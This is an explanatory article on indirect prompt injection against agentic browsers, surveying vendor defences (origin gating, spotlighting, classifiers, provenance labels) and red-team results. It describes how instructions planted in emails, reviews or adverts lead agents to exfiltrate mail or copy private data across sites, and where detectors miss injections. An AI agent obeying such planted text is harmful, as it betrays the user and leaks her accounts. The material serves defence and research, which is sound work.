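# Red-teaming, incident response and layered defences for agentic browsers

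## How a web page can take over a browser agent

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, that lets an AI agent read and act on pages for the user. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as finding a restaurant and booking a table, and the agent opens sites, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft have released agentic browsers since 2025.

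Text on a page can change what a browser agent does next, a weakness ordinary browsers lack. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a page, email or review, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent in its own chat window. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this the primary new threat to every agentic browser. Google layers several defences to make causing harm "difficult and costly" for attackers. Whether these defences succeed depends largely on how the attacks exploit the way the agent operates.

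### The agent's loop

The browser agent is the AI agent inside the browser, including the model that plans its actions. That model is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It cannot act on the web by itself. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight such systems and describes the loop that connects model and browser. Software around the model gives it a description of the current page. The model returns an action, such as typing into a field, clicking a link or going to a new address, and the browser carries it out. The loop then ends or repeats with the resulting page.

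The description of the page can take several forms. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. Other agents can work from the page's text or its underlying code. In every case the model needs the page to choose the next step, since it cannot put a T-shirt in a basket without first finding the button. Cutting the planning model off from page content would therefore stop the injections, but the product would no longer work.

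A language model receives text as one long sequence of tokens, which are fragments of roughly a word or less. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the latest page. Google (2026), in its June guidance for developers of browser agents, explains that models are susceptible to injection because they treat instructions and data as a single run of tokens. Developers can add a label to show where the page begins, but the label is just more tokens. They can also train the model to give the user's words more weight, which makes injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Database programmers solved a similar problem years ago by sending the command separately from the data, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, and Google concludes that nobody can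 guarantee safety inside the model itself.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise her unread email. On the first turn of the loop, the model receives the request and a description of the inbox, and chooses to open the top message. The browser opens it and adds its text to the model's input, and the model moves on to the next message. The third message looks like an enquiry from a supplier, but it also contains an instruction, which the user cannot see but the agent processes, to send certain other messages to an outside address. The model's input now contains the user's instruction from several turns back and a stranger's more recent instruction, which is in the middle of the emails the model has to summarise.

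A well-trained model will usually ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. If it follows them, it searches the mailbox instead of opening the fourth message, and the browser executes that action just as it executed the earlier ones. The mail service complies because the request comes from a signed-in account. The agent may then return to its task and produce a good summary. Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection describes nearly the same case, in which an agent is drafting replies to meeting requests and confidential mail leaves the account while the user waits for the drafts.

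The attacker in this example gets in by sending an email, which anyone can do, and needs neither a flaw in the browser's code nor a stolen password. The attack breaks the assumption that the agent will treat text in an inbox only as material to summarise.

### Why browsers are a hard case

Any AI system that reads untrusted documents has this problem, but Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing makes it worse. First, every page, embedded document, advert and script could contain a malicious instruction. Second, an attacker who influences the agent can make it do many things, from filling in forms to downloading files. Parker's list of entry points includes malicious sites, user reviews and iframes, which display content from elsewhere within a page and often carry adverts. So an attacker might be able to use a review on a reputable shop's site or a paid advert, and doesn't need to own a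 website or break into one.

This makes the usual advice to users hard to follow. Anthropic's help page advises starting with trusted sites and avoiding those with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, that rules out the user's inbox, most large shops and every social network. The user also doesn't choose every page the agent visits. Ukani and colleagues give the example of a request to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check the calendar and make a reservation. The agent has to visit several sites the user never named, look up her location and plans, and then change a record on someone else's server.

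Sites have also begun to offer agents tools through WebMCP, which lets web developers expose functions that an agent can call directly, without having to find buttons. In its guidance, Google warns that attackers can exploit these tools in two ways. A hostile site can put instructions in its tools' names or descriptions, and an honest site's tool can return a third party's comment that contains an injection.

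The damage a hijacked agent can do depends largely on which accounts the user is logged in to. When a user signs in, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to identify her. An agent working in that browser has the same access she does. Ukani and colleagues mention stored credentials, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts among the things an agent can reach. Some agents run in the user's everyday browser profile, while Browser Use, one of the eight agents they studied, opens Chrome with a separate profile that holds none of her history or passwords. The study found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. These ranged from disabled browser protections to personal details that agents filled into forms, and are not a count of successful injections.

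The same-origin policy, the browser's long-standing rule for keeping sites apart, does little to contain a hijacked browser agent. It stops content from one origin reading or changing content from another. Two pages share an origin only if their scheme (such as HTTPS), host (the server name) and port all match. A script on a shop's page therefore cannot read the webmail in the next tab, even though the same person is signed in to both. But the policy restricts only the code in pages. Users can still copy text from one tab to another, and so can a browser agent, because it acts with the user's access. Tasks often require this, as when an agent collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker warns that an attacker who takes over an agent with no limits on where it can go effectively bypasses Site Isolation, the Chrome mechanism that keeps different sites in separate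 processes. The attacker can then read the user's mail through the agent, even though the same-origin policy still applies to every script.

### The products in December 2026

Google's browser assistant, Gemini in Chrome, carries out multi-step tasks through a feature called auto browse. Google first restricted auto browse to its two most expensive subscriptions, AI Pro and AI Ultra. In early December it added the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. The feature also runs on Android. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, described the American rollout in August, though McNeal dates the Android version to May. India followed in October, with a daily limit of 20 requests on Pro and 200 on Ultra, according to Hindustan Times'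 *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device*.

By OpenAI's timetable, ChatGPT Atlas is no longer a separate product. OpenAI launched it in October 2025 as a full browser for macOS, with agent mode in preview for paying users, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. In July 2026 the company gave users about thirty days' notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs them to the ChatGPT desktop app for deeper agentic work and to an extension for help inside Chrome. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, interpreted this as a change of strategy rather than a retreat. Security findings about Atlas therefore concern a discontinued browser, but its successors do the same kind of work and open the same kind of web page.

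Claude in Chrome is an extension, not a browser. Anthropic released it as a research preview in August 2025 and now offers it on all paid plans, but still calls the Chrome version a beta.

Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser, meant to replace the user's existing one. It came out in the summer of 2025 and reached Android and iOS about a year later. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported in September that Perplexity had put browser control behind paid credits, which annoyed existing subscribers. Comet remains on the market, but in late November users filed a class action alleging that it sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even when they have switched off access to their browsing history. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reported the allegations before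 Perplexity had responded. The case concerns Perplexity's own data collection, not injection.

Microsoft's arrangement is the most confusing of the five. It tested Copilot Mode in its Edge browser from July 2025, then retired the name in May 2026. Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge* explained that it did so because the features had become part of Edge itself. For consumers, the agent is Browse with Copilot, which Microsoft has been rolling out to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. For companies, Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced agentic browsing as a limited preview in May. It became generally available on 17 November through Copilot Cowork, which hands logins and payments back to the user, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026).

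Microsoft and Anthropic advise customers to keep sensitive information away from the agent. The advice is sensible, but the appeal of these products depends on access to people's accounts.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

Google's June guidance divides the available protections into deterministic ones, which are precisely reproducible, and probabilistic ones, which depend on a language model. A deterministic defence is a fixed rule that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output. A length limit is about the simplest example. The code counts the tokens in a tool's response and rejects the response if there are too many. The wording of an injection can't override the limit, but a short injection still gets through because the code checks only length. Google recommends the limit because more untrusted text leaves more room for a sophisticated attack, and because an overfull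 input makes the model reason worse.

A probabilistic defence relies on a model's judgement, so it fails some of the time. In spotlighting, Google's main example, the developer marks off the untrusted content and tells the model to treat it as data, never as instructions. Google considers simple markers adequate only when the risk is low. For higher risks, it suggests encoding the untrusted text before the model receives it, which makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the text to use it, and may then obey instructions it finds there.

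Many real layers combine deterministic code with a model's probabilistic judgement. In spotlighting, code encodes the untrusted text, but the model has to follow the instructions about how to treat it. Google's guidance lists a label that marks a tool's output as untrusted among its deterministic guardrails, but explains it among the probabilistic ones. Both placements are reasonable, since the label is either present or absent but protects nobody unless the model acts on it. For Chrome's limits on where the agent may go, a model judges which origins are relevant to the task, and the browser can then enforce the answer. If an attacker can defeat a layer just by fooling the model, the layer is only as reliable as the model, even if its code works correctly.

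### How vendors measure failure

Vendors find out how often their defences fail by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems, or inviting others to, so that they find weaknesses before real attackers do. Chrome's team has automated systems that generate malicious test sites. Anthropic has human researchers who continuously probe its agent, and it also enters outside contests.

A fixed list of known attacks is a poor test because developers can train the model on the list and get a misleadingly good result. A more demanding test uses an adaptive attacker, human or automated, who changes the attack depending on how the defence responds. Anthropic's internal attacker tries and combines many techniques already known to work, and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's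 goal. If 14 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the ASR is 1.4%. Anthropic reported that rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, but cautioned that even 1% is a meaningful risk. Parker describes engineers using the ASR in everyday work, changing something in Chrome and rerunning the attacks to see at once whether the rate has moved.

An attack success rate (ASR) is much less informative about a fixed rule. The token counter rejects every response over the limit and passes every response under it, so the tester learns nothing new by repeating the same attempt. She has to look for a case that the rule does not cover.

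## Fixed rules that limit what the agent can read and do

Chrome's broadest fixed rule, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent can use during a task. The same-origin policy does not contain a hijacked agent, but the browser can still block sites that the task does not need.

### Keeping the agent to relevant sites

In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read content from read-only origins, but it can click and type only on read-writable ones, which it can also read. The planning model proposes each new origin, and a gating function decides whether the task calls for it. This function never receives untrusted web content, so an attacker who plants text on a page cannot give it instructions directly.

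Ordinary browser code can then enforce the decision, partly by withholding content from the model. This matters most for iframes, which may contain adverts from a different origin than the page. If an advert's origin is outside the readable set, Chrome leaves the advert out of what it sends the model, although the user still sees it. An injection in the advert then fails however well the attacker wrote it, because no model has to judge the text. Chrome also sorts the agent's tool calls into reads and writes and checks that each one suits the task.

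Suppose a user has a recipe open and asks the agent to order the ingredients from her usual grocer. She is also signed in to her webmail in another tab. The planner proposes the recipe site for reading and the grocer's site for reading and writing, and the gating function approves both. A comment under the recipe contains an injection meant to steal private messages from her mailbox. If the model obeys it, the planner proposes opening the webmail. That origin is in neither set, because the task doesn't involve mail, so Chrome refers the proposal to the gating function, which has received information about the shopping but not the comment. If it refuses, as it should, the inbox never loads and the model has no messages to leak.

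The origin rules don't stop an attacker with a smaller aim. If an injected comment gets the agent to put an expensive brand of olive oil in the basket, the agent is reading from a readable site and writing to a writable one, so the rules permit every step. Only the alignment critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes each action, or the user at the checkout can then stop the purchase. The gap is more serious on a site full of private data. A user who wants a summary of her email has to let the agent into her webmail, and an injected message there can get the agent to leak her other emails without leaving the origin.

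A model also helps to decide which origins fall within the boundary. When the planner proposes visiting a new origin, a variant of the alignment critic judges its relevance, and Chrome uses the same critic when a page navigates somewhere by itself. Attackers cannot write to this critic, but they can influence the planner whose proposals it assesses. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision resists malicious input. Relevance is easy to judge for the grocery order, but harder for a request to sort out next month's trip, which could plausibly involve mail, a calendar, a bank and a dozen travel sites.

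Stricter gating would improve security but break more tasks. Many pages put useful content, such as maps and booking calendars, in frames from other companies, and an agent that cannot read those frames may fail for no reason the user can see. Parker concedes that the balance is hard to get right before Google knows how the limits affect people's tasks.

### What Google has shipped since

Google's first version was simpler than the design. In December 2025, Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set. This seems to mean that it had no category for sites the agent may read but not change, and no list for withholding unrelated frames. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in tests that Gemini in Chrome could answer questions about frames from other origins, which is consistent with this interpretation.

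It is unclear from later updates whether Chrome has added the read-only set. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning its layers on real-world use and had built more attack datasets to test them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the limits again for business customers. It said that Chrome restricts the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but mentioned neither a separate read-only set nor hidden frames. Google may have added both without announcing them.

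The code of Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, shows the gate in more detail. Its *execution engine* defines four outcomes when the agent tries to navigate. The agent can move freely within the same origin. One static list allows certain other destinations, and a second blocks destinations without offering the user a choice. A further check decides what happens with any destination on neither list. The same-origin comparison and the lists are deterministic, but the lists cover only the sites that someone has thought to include.

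Another Chromium file, *actor features*, contains switches for that further check. Depending on the settings, Chrome can ask the user to confirm a new origin or rely on a call to a server. Another switch sets whether Chrome restricts access by origin or by site, a broader unit that usually includes all of a domain's subdomains. If a company runs its shop and its webmail on two subdomains, restricting access by site would let an agent that needs the shop into the webmail as well. The code doesn't show which settings users have.

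Some content has an "opaque" origin, which matches no other origin. When Chrome decides whether to ask the user about such content, it uses the origin of the page the content came from. According to a comment in Chromium's *execution engine*, this goes against the project's own security guidance, but distinguishing between the two origins would confuse users.

### Addresses, sensitive sites and passwords

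An agent can leak data just by visiting a web address, because the address can contain arbitrary text that the server receives with the request. An attacker who gets the model to include private information in an address can therefore obtain it when the agent visits that address. To prevent this, Chrome checks each address that the model generates and permits only known, public URLs. An address containing a user's private details is very unlikely to be one of these, so the check stops the leak without having to assess why the model generated the address.

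Parker does not explain how Chrome decides that a URL is known and public. A strict check would presumably reject the many legitimate URLs that are neither, such as the page for one customer's order or a link to an unlisted document. The check also covers only this one route, so it does not apply to data that the agent types into a form on a permitted site.

Chrome checks the agent's destination against a list of banking, medical and similar sites, and asks the user before the agent visits one. A setting in the *actor features* file can make such a navigation fail outright. Claude in Chrome is stricter and keeps its agent off some sensitive sites, including banks. Chromium's *site policy* (2025) adds grounds for blocking that are unrelated to a site's subject, such as a bare numerical address in place of a domain name, a domain that resembles a better-known one, or a link that would open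 another program. All these checks are predictable and need little computation, but a list of sensitive sites is bound to be incomplete. It may omit a small clinic's patient portal, for example, whose records can be as private as those of a national hospital.

Chrome also denies the model direct access to stored passwords. If the agent needs to sign in, the user has to approve it, and Google Password Manager then supplies the credentials. A hijacked agent therefore cannot reveal the user's saved passwords to an attacker, but it may not need to, because the cookie gives it access to the account once the sign-in is complete. A separate password manager does not protect passwords that the user types. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude in Chrome and the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas could read a password from a page even when the field displayed only dots.

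A logged-out mode removes the cookie as well. In Atlas, the agent could see pages as the signed-in user saw them only after she switched agent mode to its logged-in state. Without that access, an injection could still send the agent to the wrong place or distort its answer, but it could not reach her mail. Of all these rules, this one limits the damage most, but it also rules out the most tasks, such as checking her calendar or reordering her usual groceries. The Atlas setting persisted, so a user who logged the agent in for one task left it logged in for the next.

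Companies can add their own rules. Berschadski writes that Chrome Enterprise Premium applies a company's existing data-transfer controls to the agent, and that the agent cannot open or export anything the employee could not. However, an attacker who hijacks the agent usually wants the access the employee already has.

### Asking the user

Chrome asks the user for confirmation in two kinds of case. In the first, code can recognise the trigger from a list or an event, such as a navigation to a listed bank or the use of the password manager. Chrome will then ask every time, however the model interprets the page. In the second, the system has to recognise that an action is consequential, such as a purchase, a payment or a message. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" in these cases and compares the mechanism to Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy the team is still improving.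 If the classifier misses an unusual checkout page, Chrome won't ask the user to confirm the purchase.

Google's later descriptions sound firmer. Berschadski calls Chrome the enforcement mechanism and writes that it requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, told Indian readers in October that users must approve sensitive actions. Chrome can enforce the wait for approval in code once it has stopped the agent, but unless Google has replaced the classifier since December 2025, a model still has to classify the action as sensitive first.

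A confirmation request also helps only if the user reads it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, these requests often stopped simple injection attempts, but the users were security researchers expecting an attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that ordinary users do not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts make them pay less attention. The studies they cite, from 2007 to 2010, include work on phishing warnings in browsers and on Windows account-control prompts. None of them measured how often people approve a browser agent's actions without reading the request, but they still give reason for caution, because an agent may ask for approval several times in one task and nearly every request will be harmless.

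### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how much of the same-origin policy still applies in seven agentic browsers. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest macOS version of each browser. They put test pages on two separate domains and questioned each agent by hand to find out whether it could read a frame or tab from another origin, what it could see of the user's typing, and whether it would enter text on instructions from the user or the page. They assumed that some injection would eventually work and examined what the browser would then let the agent do, without trying to invent sophisticated injections themselves.

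| Product tested | Read frames from another origin | Entered text when the user asked | Entered text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission |
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No |
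| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

An agent that can both read across origins and act on pages is dangerous because it can copy content from one site into a form that an attacker controls on another. The researchers demonstrated this theft in Atlas's agent mode, where an outer page took content from a frame inside it and a frame took content from the page around it. Theft by the frame is the greater worry because a malicious advert could do it. An outer page has fewer targets, since sites with private data now seldom let unrelated sites embed them in a usable form.

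Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, but their models refused the simple instructions that the researchers placed on pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in these products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. A deterministic defence has in effect become a probabilistic one. Claude in Chrome worried them most because, as an extension, it could run its own code inside any page or frame. They demonstrated this by asking the agent directly to do it, without a working injection.

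The safest designs were also the least capable. In Firefox, the user pressed a button to request a summary, and the browser sent the model only the text of the outer page, without any frames. The agent could not act at all. Copilot in Edge also showed no sign of frames in its input, but it was the only agent that read tabs from several origins without asking permission. At the time, it could not type or click. Microsoft has since added agentic browsing to Edge, so Copilot's good result does not apply to the current product.

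Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found a weakness that requires no injection. Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet could all draw on content from earlier pages. If a user asked about a fake bank site, the agent might later give that site's phone number as the real bank's. Restricting which sites the agent may visit does not remove information it has already retained.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. The objection has some basis, since in the simple test of whether an agent would obey a page, the researchers' own prompt told it to do so. But the researchers were asking what an injection can do once it succeeds, and the objection is not relevant to that question. According to the paper,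 Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. But the website that Roesner and Kohlbrenner maintain for the study lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that did not reply, and lists Perplexity in neither group, so at least one entry is probably a mistake.

### Labelling data by where it came from

A few months later, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the injections that the Washington study had left out, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). In their benchmark, SOPBench, the agent first handles private information on one site, such as an airline or a pharmacy. It then visits a site from another origin, such as a discussion forum, that contains an injection meant to make it post the information. The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, which keeps real data out of the experiment.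 A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes the exact data the attacker wanted.

Wang and colleagues ran Atlas three times on each of the 50 pairings, and their results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. They ran BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, 100 times on each pairing, and the violation rate varied widely with the model and the pages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, hand-written injections moved pharmacy data to a Reddit-style page in 5% of runs. When an attacking model refined the injections after each failure, the figure rose to 31%. Where the attacker owned the destination page, as with an online form, attacks almost always succeeded in most pairings.

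Some violations happened without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page as a frame, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything visible and write the summary into the outer page. BrowserOS copied the private data there every time. The agent did not leak data this way when it visited the two sites one after the other without an injection, so the result is specific to frames. This supports withholding unrelated frames from the agent, as Chrome's fuller design would.

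Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, tracks where data came from instead of restricting where the agent can go. When the agent reads data from a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. If the agent summarises or combines data, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard checks the text's labels. If any of them differs from the page's origin, the browser holds the action back and asks the user to approve or deny it.

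With SOPGuard in BrowserOS, the violation rate fell to zero across the benchmark. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many of them as before. However, Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the rate measures whether SOPGuard interrupts the agent and leaves out careless approvals. SOPGuard would also interrupt the grocery order, because the ingredients carry the recipe site's label when the agent types them into the grocer's search box. The task completion scores do not measure how tiresome such interruptions might become.

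SOPGuard also depends on a model. Comparing two origins is deterministic, but software cannot easily determine which earlier pages contributed to a summary, so SOPGuard asks the agent itself. The researchers rejected labelling every output with every site visited so far, which would need no model, because it would cause constant false alarms. They scored the agent's answers by the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of origins, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. An extra label causes an unnecessary prompt, but a missing label is more serious because it can let private data through without any prompt.

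An adaptive attacker could therefore try to corrupt the labels as well as hijack the agent. Wang and colleagues tested this in 100 cases. Hand-written attacks hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly but needed many more queries. The attacker has to make the model get two things wrong at once, which is harder, but the researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist. Labels also don't prevent harm within a single origin. For example, if a message in the user's inbox makes the agent forward another message from the same inbox, every label matches.

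### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 for AI agents in general, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL, explains that the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it. That model cannot send instructions back to the planning model, so text in the document cannot add a step to the plan.

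A document can still corrupt a value that the agent reads from it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's email address in an invoice and send the supplier a contract. An attacker who has tampered with the invoice cannot change those steps, but can substitute another address. To limit this risk, CaMeL attaches a record called a capability to every value. The capability lists where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the tool, the values and their capabilities against a policy, and allows or denies the call. The policy could block sending a confidential contract to an address from an untrusted file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts the system's permissions as a whole. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can use injected instructions to send data out in a plausible message.

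CaMeL's guarantees depend on policies that someone has to write and on the programming language used for its plans. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, features inherited from Python make the plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

The scheme suits browsing poorly. A planner can write its program in advance if it has a known set of tools, such as one that searches invoices and one that sends mail. It can't do this for an unfamiliar website, so Chrome's planner still reads page content. Google credits CaMeL as partial inspiration for Chrome's alignment critic, but the critic is an isolated model that checks the plan rather than writing it.

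Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that a general-purpose agent cannot safely browse unsupervised with access to banking, email and company systems, and that developers should build specialised agents and enforce their limits in code. For an agent that only files expense claims, a person can write the list of permitted origins by hand, so no model has to decide what belongs on it, but nobody can write that list in advance for an assistant that goes wherever its user asks. Vardanyan has a commercial stake in the question because he founded FillApp, which operates a browser agent.

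## Models that judge pages and actions

A general-purpose agent reads pages that no list covers, and the sites a user sends it to can contain hostile text. Developers therefore use models for judgements that fixed rules cannot make. Chrome marks page text as untrusted before the planning model reads it, and Google has trained that model to resist instructions in the text. Chrome also runs a prompt-injection classifier on each page while the planner works. After the planner chooses an action, an alignment critic approves or vetoes it.

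### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model to treat it only as data. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text using a scheme such as Base64, which a capable model can decode.

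The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection that told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. Warning the model about injections made little difference, but delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text.

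Delimiters are the weakest way to mark untrusted text because they work only if the attacker cannot reproduce the closing marker. Google warns that an attacker who guesses the marker can make the rest of an injection appear to be outside the untrusted block. Encoding removes this weakness because it converts the attacker's text along with everything around it.

These results come from 2023 models and one simple attack that was not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how misleading such tests can be. It tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules) with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. The Microsoft figures are good evidence that spotlighting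 stops careless attackers, but little evidence that it stops determined ones.

### Training the planner

Training can make the planner more likely to ignore instructions in marked text. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at many tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Claude works through simulated web content that contains injections, and earns a reward when it recognises a malicious instruction and refuses to comply, even if the instruction looks official or urgent. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and can add new ones as its red team finds them.

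Earlier research suggested that such training would make a model worse at following legitimate instructions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind avoided any noticeable loss by training carefully. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

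Shi and colleagues do not consider training sufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance. Developers also cannot read what a model has learned as they could a rule in code. They can only test the model and infer how it will behave on pages they have not tried.

### Checking each page

Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection. It runs in parallel with the planning model, so the planner can start without waiting for a verdict. If the classifier flags a page as a deliberate attempt to target the model, Chrome prevents actions based on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything that might influence the model.

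Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's input, including images and deceptive buttons. When the classifiers detect an attack, they adjust Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has improved both the detection and the response, which helped lower the attack success rate against every model it tested.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a classifier system in more detail. The researchers first flag every tool that might return untrusted content, such as web pages, emails and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, the system extracts the raw content and removes any model-written summary, because an attacker might have influenced the summary. It then splits long pages into chunks, which the classifier examines all at once.

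If the classifier flags any chunk, the system withholds the whole page. The agent receives a notice instead, so it can change course and tell the user. Without the notice, the agent might treat the missing page as a tool failure and try again. The notice leaves out the details of the injection because they might influence the agent or help the attacker improve the injection.

Blocking a page when any chunk is flagged is cautious, but it also blocks some clean pages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of clean chunks and its errors were independent, a clean page of ten chunks would have almost a 10% chance of being blocked. The rule can also miss an injection whose parts are far apart on the page, because each chunk may look harmless by itself. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

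### Where detectors go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 model configurations on 3,680 pages, about half of which contained attacks. They compared detection across kinds of attack using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed, so random guessing would score 50%.

The detectors averaged 76.0% on attacks that used languages other than English, compared with 80.2% to 85.0% on each of the other ten attack types. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors depend heavily on features of English.

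Placement mattered more. Average accuracy was between 86.8% and 91.6% for injections in hidden parts of a page, such as code comments and invisible form fields, but only about 75% for injections worked into visible paragraphs. Accuracy was lower still for footers and table cells, though the footer result rests on 15 samples and the table result on two. Detectors also did better on blunt commands than on instructions disguised as routine business language. *WAInjectBench*, a separate test of detectors for web agents, similarly found that some detectors could catch explicit instructions but largely failed when the attack contained none.

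The researchers then trained their own classifier, which caught 84.1% of attacks and took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 23 and 36 seconds, far too long to check every page. But the trained classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 on placements missing from its training data.

### The same page with and without an attack

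A classifier can score well on a benchmark without learning to recognise injections. If most attacked pages are forum threads and most clean ones are news articles, it can learn to tell forums from news instead. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing each attacked page with the same page without the injection.

Their benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 38,675 of these pairs. In 32,187 of them, the injection comes from a live website that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy. The remaining pairs reuse injections from the earlier benchmark.

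About 86% of the injections are in paragraphs, user posts, shared documents or messages. Only about 6% are in the five kinds of hidden placement that detectors handled best in the earlier study, so the detectors' weakness on visible text matters a good deal in practice. The language problem looks less serious, because roughly nine in ten injections contain English, and when an injection shares no language with its page, the injection is usually in English. Chen and colleagues count languages and placements but do not measure how well the detectors perform on each.

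The researchers do compare the forms in which an agent might receive a page. HTML is the page's underlying code, and Markdown is a simplified text version. An accessibility tree is the structured outline of text and controls that a browser produces for screen readers. They confirmed that each injection survived in every form, including a screenshot. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, with the share of clean pages that the detector wrongly flagged in brackets.

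| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) | 93.3 (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 (21.0%) | 89.0 (21.2%) | 89.7 (19.1%) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) | Not tested |
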